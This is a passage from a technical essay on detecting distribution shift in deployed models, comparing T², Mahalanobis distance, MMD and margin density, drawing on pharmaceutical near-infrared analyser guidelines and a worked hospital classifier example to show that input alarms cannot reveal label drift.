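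This calculation assumes that the extra variables add no information about the change. If they shift too, the noncentrality rises and may offset the larger number of variables. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) makes the same assumption in a benchmark that includes T², holding the length of the shift fixed while the dimension goes from 2 to 2,500. It sets the limit for T² by pooling the two samples, repeatedly shuffling which inputs count as reference and which as new, and recomputing the statistic. If the inputs are independent, this controls false alarms even when the data are not normal, but T² still loses power as the dimension grows.

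Keeping 20 principal components out of 768 is risky because the chance of an alarm depends on how much of the shift they capture. The chance is back to 56% if they capture the whole shift, but 19% if they capture half the noncentrality and 1% if they capture none.

### Which representation detects the most shifts

The best-known comparison of detectors is by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018). *Failing Loudly* used two collections of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the objects and animals of CIFAR-10. The researchers added noise to test images, rotated, moved or enlarged them, removed part of one class, and made tiny alterations designed to fool a classifier. They varied the strength of most changes and the share of images affected (10%, 50% or all). Each detector was given between 10 and 10,000 test images and used a 5% significance level, and the results were averaged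 over five random splits of the data.

The representations included the raw pixels, 32 principal components, 32 numbers from an autoencoder (trained or left with random weights), and the 10 class probabilities from an image classifier. The researchers either ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each dimension, with a correction for multiple tests, or tested all dimensions together with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD compares the average similarity of inputs within each sample with the similarity between samples, and doesn't require a covariance matrix. They didn't test T². The table gives the share of simulated shifts detected.

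| Representation and test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, separate tests | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components, separate tests | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Class probabilities, separate tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Class probabilities, MMD | 16% | 35% | 50% | not run |

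Class probabilities did best overall, and an operator already has them. Detection varied widely by type of shift, though. With class probabilities and separate tests, 20 images were enough to detect every case in which all the images came from one class and some were also distorted. Faint noise went undetected 90% of the time even with 10,000 images.

Some of the detected shifts were harmless. When the reference photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones showed them from the other, the tests detected the change but the classifier was just as accurate. The tests also detected a difference between MNIST's standard training and test sets, apparently because the sixes lean slightly differently.

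To identify harmful shifts, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to distinguish reference images from new ones, and obtained labels for the images it most confidently identified as new. They report approximating the model's accuracy with 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than images. This method is useful for finding harmful shifts, but it can't replace a random label audit, because the labelled images are the most unusual ones and the model may do much better on the rest.

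### Recent tests on images

Since then, researchers have tested Mahalanobis distances on much larger networks, mostly to recognise single foreign images. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) covers 44 networks that classify photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Müller and Hein measured how far each image's embedding was from the nearest class mean, set the threshold to wrongly reject 5% of ordinary images, and tested the method on five collections of foreign images. It missed 42.5% of foreign images on average, ranging from 20% for the best network to 96% for the worst.

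Müller and Hein trace much of this variation to the length of the embeddings. T² assumes roughly normally distributed data, in which the lengths would be nearly constant, but for many networks the lengths vary widely. Images with short embeddings get low scores whether they are foreign or not, so plain black images can go undetected. Dividing every embedding by its own length before computing the distance reduced the average miss rate to 34.9% and improved the results for all but three networks. An operator who does this can no longer detect changes that affect only the length, but on these benchmarks the improvement clearly outweighed that loss.

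Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested shift detection on single images and on batches in the same setting. They trained networks on one collection of aerial photographs and applied them to others with matching categories. The accuracy of their smallest network fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on one of these. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.773, the highest of six single-image scores. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen image from a new collection scores higher than one from the training collection, so 0.5 is chance. At a threshold that correctly classified 95% of one group, the distance misclassified 85% of the other.

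Batch tests on the same embeddings did much better, and one of them, the Cramér–von Mises test, had consistently high detection rates with only 16 images. To see why batches help, suppose both groups' scores were normal with equal spread. An AUROC of 0.773 would then put their averages 1.06 standard deviations apart. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a single foreign image would raise an alarm 10% of the time, but the average score of 16 such images would do so 97% of the time. However, the published detection rates cover only shifted batches, so a test that raised too many false alarms would also look good on them.

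### Prompts to language models

User prompts to language models also drift. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compares samples of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. It uses MAUVE, an embedding-based measure of overlap on which 1 means that two samples are alike. Random samples scored 0.96, samples from different periods 0.54, samples from different groups of users 0.61, and samples from different places only about 0.05. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, barely distinguished any of these from random samples, so an operator who monitored only perplexity would have seen little drift.

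They also fine-tuned models on one set of prompts and compared them with models fine-tuned on data like the test prompts, using GPT-4o to judge the answers. Models trained on earlier months lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. Models trained on other groups of users lost 87%, although drift measured by MAUVE was slightly smaller between groups than over time. The amount of drift was therefore a poor guide to how much performance fell across these settings. The design probably exaggerates the contrast, because in the comparisons over time both models' training data included the earlier months, which made the models more alike.

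Automated prompts also complicate drift alarms. According to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), 39% of a later, larger version of WildChat consists of templates, which the paper defines as 500-character openings shared by at least 100 conversations. Their number surged after September 2024. One program that sends the same template thousands of times can move the average embedding even if nobody else changes their behaviour. Those prompts are also far from independent, so a limit that treats them as independent observations will produce false alarms.

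For single prompts, a distance can rank inputs backwards. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) used nine numbers to summarise how a small language model processes each text, then computed each text's distance from a reference set of 200 to 250 normal texts. On hate speech, with texts of similar length, the AUROC was 0.444, so hateful messages tended to look more normal than harmless ones. A classifier trained with labels on the same nine numbers reached 0.644, so the numbers did contain information that separated the two groups. The reversal also appeared in a test on toxic comments whose protocol Saghir had fixed beforehand, but it did not appear in every dataset, and the distance worked reasonably well for spam.

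The average squared distance of a group has two parts:

average T² = (ν − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (ν − μ) + tr(S⁻¹C)

Here ν is the group's mean, C is its covariance, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term measures how far the group's centre is from the reference mean, and the second measures how spread out the group is. With one variable and a reference variance of 1, a group with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an average T² of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, compared with 1 for ordinary inputs. The hateful messages had a more distant centre, but they were so tightly clustered that most individual distances were small.

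The batch T² measures the shift in the batch mean, so it might detect such a group where single-prompt scores fail, but only if the group is a large part of the batch. If the group makes up 5% of the prompts, the mean moves only 5% of the way towards it, and the noncentrality is 1/400 of what it would be if the whole batch came from that group.

Saghir also found that text length can make a detector look much better than it is. One score's AUROC for spam fell from 0.919 to 0.530 when he compared only messages of similar length.

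### Changes that the representation hides

Any reduction maps many different inputs to the same vector, so the inputs can shift while the distribution of the vectors stays fixed. Rabanser and colleagues note this possibility but consider it very unlikely unless somebody causes it deliberately. It seems more likely for a network with a narrow task. If the hospital trained its network only to recognise pneumonia, an X-ray might have almost the same embedding with or without a broken rib, and the drift alarm would miss a sudden rise in fractures.

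Operators can train a representation to reveal a change they already have in mind. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) fine-tunes embeddings on pairs of clean prompts and prompts with hidden malicious instructions, which makes the difference easier to detect. Operators can also train a representation to ignore harmless changes. *TabMF* (2026) represents a whole table as one vector, designed to stay the same under transformations that don't matter. Across nine prediction tasks, the distance between the vectors for familiar and shifted data had a rank correlation of 0.933 with the published loss of accuracy. This correlation is strong, but nine tasks are too few to rely on.

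No embedding can reveal concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) confirms this with TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables. When only the relationship between inputs and labels changed, accuracy collapsed, but the paper's detector did no better than it had with no shift.

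## When chemical analysers call for a laboratory check

Drug and fuel manufacturers have a problem similar to the hospital's. They want to know the composition of everything they make, but laboratory analysis is slow and usually destroys the sample. A near-infrared instrument can scan the same sample quickly without damaging it, and a statistical model then predicts the composition from the scan. The laboratory result is the label, and T² and the residual help the manufacturer judge whether the model applies to the sample. This is the closest working precedent for using input alarms to decide when to obtain labels, and it is fairly old. The fuel industry's standard, ASTM International's *Validation of the Performance of Multivariate Online, At-Line, and Laboratory Infrared Spectrophotometer Based Analyzer Systems* (2019), dates back to 1997.

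### One tablet from scan to model update

Near-infrared light has slightly longer wavelengths than visible red light. Different chemical bonds absorb different wavelengths, so a tablet's spectrum, the amount of light the tablet absorbs at each wavelength, depends on what the tablet contains. A spectrum often has a thousand or more values, and neighbouring values are strongly correlated, so manufacturers summarise it with a few components. The usual method, partial least squares, resembles principal component analysis but chooses components that also help predict the quantity of interest.

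Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a manufacturer makes tablets that should contain 100 mg of a drug. It scans 200 tablets, has a laboratory measure the drug in each, and fits a model with four components. The 200 tablets have to include the variation the manufacturer expects in production, such as different suppliers, particle sizes and moisture levels. The manufacturer also needs a separate set of tablets to test the model, because the software may have found chance correlations, as the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the use of near infrared spectroscopy by the pharmaceutical industry* (2014) warns.

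In routine use, the manufacturer scans a tablet and computes T² and Q before looking at the prediction. With four components and 200 reference tablets, the 1% limit for T² is about 14. If a tablet has a T² of 5, a Q below its limit and a predicted content of 99 mg, the manufacturer accepts the prediction without sending the tablet to the laboratory.

The next tablet has a T² of 6 but a Q three times its limit, and the model predicts 94 mg. Its filler comes from a new supplier and absorbs light at wavelengths where the old filler did not. The European Medicines Agency calls it poor scientific practice to use such a prediction. The manufacturer sends the tablet to the laboratory, which finds 100 mg, so the tablet is fine and the model's prediction was wrong. After confirming that the tablet is genuine, the manufacturer can add tablets with the new filler to the reference data and validate the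 model again.

The alarm alone could not have identified the filler as the cause. A badly aligned scanner might have produced the same Q, and in that case the right response is to fix the scanner and leave the model alone, as the FDA's *Q14 Analytical Procedure Development* (2024), the American edition of an international guideline, points out. If the manufacturer added every unusual spectrum to the reference data without investigating, the detector would stop flagging spectra from a faulty instrument.

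Sometimes the spectrum looks normal but the predicted content is outside the permitted range. The European Medicines Agency wants manufacturers to investigate such results rather than immediately refer them to the laboratory. It also tells them to avoid switching repeatedly between the spectral and laboratory methods. This makes statistical sense, because a manufacturer that laboratory-tested only the tablets that failed the spectral test would never discover its false passes.

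### Whether quiet diagnostics can replace scheduled checks

A manufacturer could save a lot of laboratory work if it were allowed to skip comparisons while T² and Q stayed below their limits. None of the main guidelines allows this as a general rule, although some are less strict than others.

ASTM has the clearest rules. It treats a result as invalid if the spectrum is an outlier. Otherwise, the result is valid only while the analyser is also passing its regular comparisons with the laboratory method, preferably made weekly. Between comparisons, the operator checks the instrument itself, preferably every day. An online analyser that produces six outliers in a row should get an extra instrument check if possible.

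A new analyser has to pass a comparison on at least 15 samples. For each one, the operator computes a range around the prediction that should contain the laboratory result 95% of the time, and the analyser passes if at least 13 of the first 15 results fall inside. If the model works as expected, the analyser passes 96% of the time. If the model's errors have doubled in size, the analyser passes about 9% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors. But an analyser with a constant bias as large as its typical error would still pass about half the time. The operator keeps counting results after the first 15, so later comparisons may reveal a bias that the first 15 did not.

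The standard excludes outliers from all these comparisons. An analyser could therefore pass every week while a growing share of production fell outside the model's range. The operator has to watch the number of outliers as well as the accuracy of the remaining predictions.

The European Medicines Agency's guideline requires every spectrum to pass a statistical test before the manufacturer applies the model, and T² is one of the suggested tests. The manufacturer also has to reappraise and revalidate the whole procedure "on a regular basis", but the agency gives no interval. Under the guideline, accuracy is normally established by comparison with the laboratory method, so a manufacturer probably could not revalidate a quantitative model without new laboratory results.

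The FDA's *Development and Submission of Near Infrared Analytical Procedures* (2021) makes non-binding recommendations, but it cites binding manufacturing regulations as the source of the duty to monitor a model's predictions and diagnostics. It suggests that companies applying for approval state how often they will verify the model and what might trigger an extra verification outside the regular schedule. The FDA considers periodic evaluation especially important for near-infrared methods because they are very sensitive to changes in materials and manufacturing. How much verification a model needs depends on how much it affects the quality of the drug.

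Q14, which is also non-binding, comes closest to the question because it lists both statistics, residuals and Hotelling's T², as possible diagnostics. It adds that manufacturers should confirm the model's performance against reference values "on a periodic and event-driven basis". Its examples of events are new known variability in the process, unexpected process events and scheduled instrument maintenance.

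Other passages in the same document are looser. The maintenance plan specifies how often to carry out confirmatory tests "if needed". An appendix describes a model that measures the drug content of tablets before their release. The manufacturer compares this model's predictions with the laboratory method at a scientifically justified frequency "or on an event-driven basis". A company might read this "or" as permission to drop the schedule, but it would still have to make comparisons after the events it had specified. The main text's examples of such events can all occur without an alarm from T² or Q. For a low-impact model used only during development, the appendix calls for comparisons only where they apply.

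Manufacturers should use the diagnostics to decide what to do with a single sample, and laboratory comparisons to check whether the model is still accurate on samples that look normal.

### Errors on flagged spectra

It may seem obvious that predictions are worse for samples with a high T², but the usual formula for their uncertainty implies only a small difference. ASTM's range extends either side of the prediction by

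U = t × SEC × √(1 + h)

where t is about 2, SEC is the model's typical error on the calibration samples, and h is the leverage, which measures how far a spectrum is from the average one. With m calibration samples, h is T²/(m − 1) + 1/m. For the tablet model, an average spectrum has a T² of about 4 and one at the limit has a T² of 14. The range for the second is only about 2% wider.

The formula assumes that the model is correct everywhere and that the only extra error comes from fitting it to 200 tablets. An outlier is risky because this assumption may fail. Nobody has checked whether the model works for spectra unlike those in the reference data, and if it doesn't, the formula can't be used to estimate the error.

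In *Tabular foundation models for robust calibration of near-infrared chemical sensing data* (2026), Reiter, Cornet and colleagues measured errors on flagged samples separately. Their benchmark contains 54 regression datasets, in which models predict quantities such as moisture, protein and starch from near-infrared spectra. For each dataset, they kept enough principal components to explain 95% of the variance in the calibration spectra, computed T² for the test spectra, and flagged those above a 95% limit. Forty-eight of the 54 datasets contained flagged spectra.

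That number is roughly what one would expect without any drift. A 95% limit flags about one ordinary spectrum in 20, so a test set of 60 ordinary spectra would contain at least one flagged spectrum 95% of the time.

Reiter and colleagues then ranked six methods on all the test samples and on the flagged ones alone. TabPFN with optimised preprocessing had the best average rank on all samples (1.8, where 1 is best), followed by ridge regression at 3.1. Partial least squares was fifth at 4.1. On the flagged samples, TabPFN still ranked best but its lead shrank, while partial least squares moved up slightly.

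This is useful for choosing a model but not for deciding whether an alarm means a loss of accuracy. The ranks would stay the same whether every method's error doubled or halved on the flagged samples. To justify a laboratory check, a manufacturer needs to know how the same model's error differs between flagged and ordinary samples.

The benchmark also used T² without Q. In earlier preprocessing trials, the researchers had noticed that choosing components by their share of the variance often keeps very few, and occasionally discards directions that vary little but contain chemical information. A spectrum that was unusual only in one of those directions would have a normal T².

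They also looked at test samples whose true values were outside the calibration range, which 23 datasets had. On these samples, the other methods did less well relative to partial least squares. But the researchers could identify such samples only because they already had the laboratory values.

### Inferential sensors and two-stage control charts

Refineries often estimate a product's composition from temperatures, pressures and flow rates, because measuring it directly is too slow or expensive for controlling the process. Engineers call a model that does this an inferential sensor. *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (Mojto, Ľubušký and colleagues, 2021) describes one at the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava that predicts a boiling property of gasoil from a single temperature, corrected for pressure. Operators were satisfied with it until changes in the feedstock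 and operating conditions made its predictions deviate significantly from the laboratory results. The plant's managers were unsure of the cause.

Comparison with laboratory measurements revealed this failure. An alarm on the sensor's one input, the corrected temperature, would have gone off only if that temperature had left its usual range. New feedstock can change the relation between temperature and composition while the temperature stays within that range. An alarm covering more of the plant might have detected the change in feedstock, but it could not have shown how wrong the sensor had become. Mojto and colleagues used T² to remove faulty measurements from the data before they designed new sensors, not as an alarm.

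A two-stage control chart specifies when to switch from a cheap measurement to an expensive one. The operator regularly measures a surrogate, a cheap variable that usually changes along with the expensive one. If the surrogate crosses its limit, the operator measures the expensive variable, and only an alarm on that variable too counts as evidence that something is wrong.

For tablets, weight can be a surrogate for drug content. Suppose a factory weighs a sample of tablets every hour. If the average weight is more than 1.96 standard errors from normal, which happens in 5% of ordinary hours, the factory sends a fresh sample to the laboratory. It sounds the final alarm if the average drug content of that sample is more than 1.28 standard errors from normal, which happens by chance 20% of the time. The combined false-alarm rate is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. The factory could get the same rate by using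 the laboratory every hour with a stricter limit of 2.58 standard errors.

Suppose the press starts to overfill the tablets, raising the average weight by 2.4 standard errors and the average drug content by 3. The two-stage chart is almost as likely to detect this as hourly laboratory tests are. It does much worse if the powder is badly mixed, so that drug content falls by 3 standard errors but weight stays the same.

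| | Laboratory every hour | Two-stage chart |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests when nothing is wrong | Every hour | One hour in 20 |
| False alarms | 1% of hours | 1% of hours |
| Chance per hour of detecting overfilled tablets | 66% | 64% |
| Chance per hour of detecting badly mixed powder | 66% | 5% |
| Average wait to detect badly mixed powder | 1.5 hours | 21 hours |

The saving depends on knowing which faults affect the surrogate. T² is a less direct surrogate than weight because it measures how unusual an input is rather than whether the prediction is wrong. The chart can be nearly useless for a fault that doesn't affect the surrogate, so a factory that relied on it would still need some laboratory tests on a fixed schedule.

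### Why tablets are easier than patients

The probability of each label given the input is much more stable for chemical analysers than for the hospital, because the way a substance absorbs light does not depend on the season or on a new medical guideline. If temperature, particle size and other physical conditions are the same, tablets with the same composition will have the same spectrum next year.

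A model may rely on something that merely accompanies the drug. The FDA's 2021 guidance gives an example from powder mixing. If the powder contains very little of the drug, the spectrum may stop changing once the main ingredients are evenly mixed, even though the drug is not.

A manufacturer also knows most of what can change, because it chooses its suppliers and schedules its maintenance. It can include different materials and conditions in the calibration data. A hospital, by contrast, may not hear that a nearby clinic has closed until the clinic's patients arrive. Tablets also do not change in response to the detector, although someone selling adulterated raw materials might try to alter them to avoid detection.

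Laboratory labels are also more informative than confirmed diagnoses, because they show the size and direction of an error rather than only whether the classifier was right. A manufacturer needs about eight laboratory comparisons to detect a bias as large as the analyser's typical error, with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. The hospital needs 354 labels to detect its classifier's fall in accuracy to 90%. Weekly checks that are affordable for a fuel analyser could therefore be far too expensive for a classifier.

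The biggest difference between a chemical model and the hospital's classifier is where their errors occur. A good chemical model is accurate for nearly all the samples within its range, so rejecting outliers removes many of the cases it might get badly wrong. The hospital's classifier makes most of its mistakes on ordinary patients, because the measurements of ill and healthy people overlap. A 1% limit on T² would flag about five patients a day. Giving them all the confirmatory test would cost $200 a day, or $73,000 a year, and might well help them. But even if the classifier were wrong about all five, about 27 of its 32.5 daily errors would be among unflagged patients.

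## Whether a change in the inputs means a loss of accuracy

An alarm on T² or Q is evidence that the inputs to the hospital's classifier have changed. The hospital wants to know whether the classifier has become less accurate, which can happen without a change in the inputs and doesn't always follow from one.

### Splitting a change in accuracy into two terms

Let p(x) be the probability of an input x, and let a(x) be the probability that the classifier is right about a patient with that input. The accuracy A is the average of a(x) over all patients:

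A = Σ p(x) a(x)

Suppose p becomes p′ and a becomes a′. Adding and subtracting Σ p′(x) a(x) gives

A′ − A = Σ [p′(x) − p(x)] a(x) + Σ p′(x) [a′(x) − a(x)]

The first sum, the input term, is the effect of the mix of patients shifting towards inputs on which the classifier is more or less accurate. The second, the label term, is the change in accuracy among patients with the same inputs. The classifier is fixed, so a(x) can change only if P(Y|X) changes. The label term is therefore zero under covariate shift. A change in the proportion of ill patients usually affects both terms.

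To put numbers on this, combine the hospital's 20 measurements into the single score that best separates the classes, with the healthy patients' mean at 0 and the ill patients' mean at 2.5. Call patients with scores between 1 and 2.5 borderline. They make up 18% of the total, and the classifier is right about 71% of them and 98.5% of everybody else:

0.18 × 0.71 + 0.82 × 0.985 = 0.935

If the borderline share rises to 30% and nothing else changes, the input term is 0.12 × (0.71 − 0.985) = −0.033, and accuracy falls to 90.2%. If the share drops to 5%, accuracy rises to 97.1%. The batch T² with a 1% limit would raise an alarm on about 25% of days after the harmful change and 33% after the beneficial one. T² is a squared distance, so it doesn't show whether the patients have become harder or easier to classify.

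Now suppose the patients stay the same but a new guideline lowers the threshold for the diagnosis. Each day, the classifier clears 17 borderline patients who now count as ill. Its accuracy on borderline patients falls from 71% to 52%, so the label term is 0.18 × (0.52 − 0.71) = −0.034. Overall accuracy falls to 90.1%, almost the same loss as before, even though the patients' measurements have not changed.

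If both changes happen at once, accuracy falls by nine points, more than the sum of the two separate losses, because the guideline now affects a larger group. The formula above includes the extra loss in the label term. Weighting the label term by the old inputs would move the extra loss to the input term, so the split between the two terms is partly a convention when both changes happen.

Which term is responsible also affects the remedy. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning with Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) shows that a fixed model's error can change while the best possible model stays the same, and that the best possible model can change while the fixed model's error stays the same. The rise in borderline patients is a covariate shift, so a new classifier may do no better than the current one. According to the paper's analysis, methods as flexible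 as decision trees can always produce one model that suits both the old and the new inputs after a covariate shift. Linear regression and support vector machines, which fit a limited family of functions, may need a different model for each.

*Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (2025) points out that the relation between inputs and labels can change without raising the error rate, for example when some patients become harder to classify and others easier. A label audit would then find the usual accuracy, even though a retrained classifier might do better.

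### Why silence cannot rule out a loss

Suppose the label term is large and negative, but the distribution of the inputs hasn't changed at all. Any detector that uses only inputs is a rule D that takes a batch x₁, …, xₙ and returns 1 for an alarm or 0 for no alarm. Before the change, the probability of an alarm is

P(alarm) = Σ D(x₁, …, xₙ) p(x₁) ⋯ p(xₙ)

where the sum covers every possible batch. After the change, p′ replaces p. But p′ equals p, so the sum is the same, and the probability of an alarm is still the false-alarm rate. The labels do not appear in the formula, so it makes no difference how many of them changed.

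The argument also holds when patients aren't independent. The joint probability of the whole sequence then replaces the product, and the two sums are still equal as long as that joint probability hasn't changed. A larger batch, a better embedding or a longer memory doesn't help. Using the classifier's predictions or confidence doesn't help either, because the classifier computes them from the inputs.

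In the most extreme case, every ill patient's measurements now indicate health and every healthy patient's indicate illness, while the overall distribution of measurements stays the same. The classifier's accuracy falls from 93.5% to 6.5%, but a daily alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate still goes off only by chance, after 100 days on average. After the new guideline, the classifier would make about 1,700 extra errors in those 100 days.

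Real inputs rarely stay exactly the same, but a tiny change raises the probability of an alarm only slightly. The increase is at most the total variation distance between the distributions of the old and new batches, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

The same distance, computed for single inputs, does limit the input term. Since a(x) is between 0 and 1, a total variation distance of 0.02 means the input term is at most two percentage points in either direction. If a detector reliably caught every change of that size or larger, the absence of an alarm would rule out a larger loss from covariate shift. T² can't do this because it misses some large changes that leave the means the same. Even a perfect detector of input changes would give no information about the label term.

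Theorists have derived similar bounds for drift in general, which add a measure of the difference between two periods to the model's old error. Hinder and colleagues note that these bounds describe the worst case, and that the measured difference can be large even when the drift doesn't affect the decision boundary.

### When the classifier ignores the sensor that drifts

Suppose one of the hospital's 20 measurements has the same distribution in ill and healthy patients and is uncorrelated with the other 19. It doesn't help to separate the classes, so the classifier gives it no weight. Its sensor then drifts, and every reading goes up by three standard deviations. For a batch of 500 patients, the average T² becomes

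500 × 3² + 20 = 4,520

The average is 20 when nothing has changed, and the alarm limit is 37.6. The alarm is certain to go off, but the classifier makes the same predictions as before, so its accuracy is still 93.5%. If the hospital responded with a label audit, it would spend $14,160 checking a classifier that the faulty sensor could not have affected.

The hospital should still fix the sensor, because somebody else may use the reading and because the fault makes the alarm useless. While the fault lasts, T² exceeds its limit every day and varies by about 134 from day to day because patients differ. A harmful shift that would normally add 20 to T² would be too small to notice against this variation. To restore the alarm, the hospital would have to leave the faulty measurement out of T² or correct its readings.

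### How often the two changes coincide

Defenders of input alarms can reply that these cases are artificial, and that in practice whatever changes the relation between inputs and labels usually changes the inputs too. A new disease, for example, brings different patients to the hospital and also changes what old symptoms indicate.

Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) write in *Time to Retrain?* that many detectors claimed to find concept drift without labels rely on the assumption that a change in the inputs means a loss of accuracy. They object that nothing guarantees this, but they give no figure for how often it holds. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) also criticizes such detectors as prone to false positives.

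Alarms are worth acting on if accuracy has usually fallen when one goes off, and silence is reassuring if an alarm usually goes off when accuracy has fallen. The defenders need both to be true. In *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) provide some evidence on both from two streams of email spam, one of phishing websites and one of network intrusions. One of the detectors they tested, HDDDM, makes a histogram of each input feature and measures how far the histograms have moved from those in the reference data. After each alarm, they obtained labels and checked whether accuracy had dropped significantly.

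HDDDM raised 12 alarms across the four streams, and the labels showed a drop in accuracy after five of them. A detector that used every label also found five drops. The counts can't be matched one to one, because each detector's alarms caused the model to be retrained at different times, but they suggest that losses of accuracy on these streams usually came with changes in the inputs. On one spam stream, however, HDDDM's useful alarm came late, which is mostly why accuracy over the whole run was 80.7% with HDDDM and 90.6% with the fully labelled detector.

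If five in every 12 of the hospital's alarms were justified, it would spend about $34,000 on audits for each real loss of accuracy it found. The true figure could easily be higher. Sethi and Kantardzic chose these streams because they drift, and spammers and hackers change their methods to defeat classifiers. Ordinary changes in a hospital's patients aren't meant to defeat its model, so a larger share of them may be harmless.

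Hospital records give some support to that suspicion. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a model on patients admitted to general internal medicine before 2018 to predict which of them would die within 14 days, then applied it to patients from each later half-year. Accuracy hardly fell, if at all. But according to the project's website, distance-based detectors, including a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, heavily flagged the later patients. A hospital that audited this model after every input alarm would have collected many labels and found little or no loss of accuracy.

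The same study also created a harmful shift by training a model only on adults aged 18 to 52 and testing it on mixtures that included much older patients. Accuracy dropped clearly as the share of older patients grew, and all the detectors flagged the change. This shift was far more extreme than any that had occurred naturally over the years, so the two experiments are consistent with very large input changes being harmful more often. A large change can still be harmless, as in the example of the ignored sensor.

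Models that read medical images can be more sensitive to input changes. Camelyon17 is a collection of microscope images of lymph nodes, used to train models to detect cancer that has spread. The hospitals that contributed the images stained and scanned their slides differently, and a model trained on images from some hospitals is less accurate on images from another. With 50 new images and a 10% significance level, the Mahalanobis variant detected the change 89% of the time. But researchers use Camelyon17 as a benchmark because they already know the shift is harmful, so it can't show what share of changes in medical images are harmful.

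Accuracy can fall without an increase in drift alarms, as it did on CIFAR-10.1. This dataset contains new photographs of the same ten categories as CIFAR-10, collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Models are less accurate on the new photographs, but in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues the Mahalanobis variant flagged only 4% of batches of 50, below the 10% expected by chance.

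None of these comparisons isolates cases where the labels change but the inputs don't, as with the hospital's new guideline. An operator has to judge how likely such changes are in its own setting. If doctors in its field often revise their definitions of disease, the absence of an input alarm should give it little reassurance that the model is still accurate.

### A more powerful input test

One way to improve an input alarm is to make it better at detecting changes of every kind. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025), a paper from American Express, takes this approach for companies with very large amounts of data. Its method is a hypothesis test on two windows of data and doesn't plot a control chart, although the abstract refers to statistical process control. The test doesn't use the deployed model.

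The test divides the training data, the reference data and the new data into equal numbers of small batches. It measures the distance from each training batch to a reference batch, and from the same training batch to a new batch. If nothing has changed, the two distances should be equal on average. A paired t-test checks whether the average difference is too far from zero to be chance. The reference batches are needed because many distance measures give positive values even for two samples from the same distribution.

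The user can choose the distance. Tan and colleagues tried MMD, earth mover's distance (the least total movement that turns one sample into the other) and Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the estimated densities. Small batches are quick to compare, so in the same computing time the test can use much more data than a permutation test, which recomputes the distance for many random shuffles.

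All the experiments used simulated, normally distributed data with 100 variables and a 5% significance level. When nothing had changed, the batched tests raised alarms 3% to 6% of the time. When the mean of every variable rose by 0.03 standard deviations, batched MMD missed the change in 25% of runs, while the permutation test with MMD missed it in 96%. Much of this advantage came from the amount of data, because the computing limit allowed the batched test 10,000 new points and the permutation test only 100. When the variables became slightly correlated, batched Kullback–Leibler divergence worked best, and separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests almost always missed the change.

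The older batch T² would be a strong alternative to batched MMD for detecting shifts in the mean. With the same 10,000 new points and 20,000 comparison points, it would detect a rise of 0.01 in every variable about 98% of the time. Batched MMD missed a rise that small in 96% of runs.

Tan and colleagues state that without labels, an operator can detect concept drift only when the inputs change too. A more sensitive test also doesn't make an alarm more relevant to accuracy. It would detect the ignored sensor's drift earlier and find more of the small, harmless changes in a hospital's patients.

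The paper's second method may be more useful for deciding when to audit. It assumes that the company has already investigated many earlier changes and knows which were real drift. It runs several tests on each change, then trains a classifier to predict from the combined results whether the drift was real. In the simulations, the best classifier was right 71% of the time, compared with 58% for the best single test. These simulations counted any change in the distribution as real drift, whether or not it would harm a model. But a hospital could train the same kind of classifier on its past audits to predict whether accuracy fell, and learn which patterns of alarms accompanied a loss of accuracy. It would need many audits first, including some after periods with no alarm.

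### Margin density

Another approach is to ignore most of the input space and watch only the region where the classifier is unsure. This is the idea behind margin density drift detection (MD3), the method that Sethi and Kantardzic proposed in the same 2017 paper. They call the region the margin, and the margin density is the share of inputs that fall inside it. For a linear support vector machine with the decision rule w·x + b, the margin contains every input for which

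|w·x + b| ≤ 1

For classifiers without such a margin, MD3 has a version that trains 20 decision trees, each on a random half of the features. An input is in the margin if the trees' combined probabilities for the two classes differ by 0.5 or less. Both versions keep a running average of the margin density and flag possible drift when it moves more than two standard deviations from its reference value in either direction. This triggers an audit, in which the operator obtains a set number of labels and retrains the model only if accuracy has fallen significantly.

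If the hospital defines the margin as its borderline patients, the reference margin density is 18%. With 500 patients a day, an alarm on this density with a 1% false-alarm rate has limits of about 13.6% and 22.4%. The table compares this alarm with the batch T² after each change described so far.

| Change | Accuracy afterwards | Daily chance of a T² alarm | Daily chance of a margin density alarm |
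|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 1% | 1% |
| Borderline share rises to 30% | 90.2% | 25% | Over 99% |
| Borderline share falls to 5% | 97.1% | 33% | Over 99% |
| Ignored sensor drifts | 93.5% | Over 99% | 1% |
| New guideline | 90.1% | 1% | 1% |

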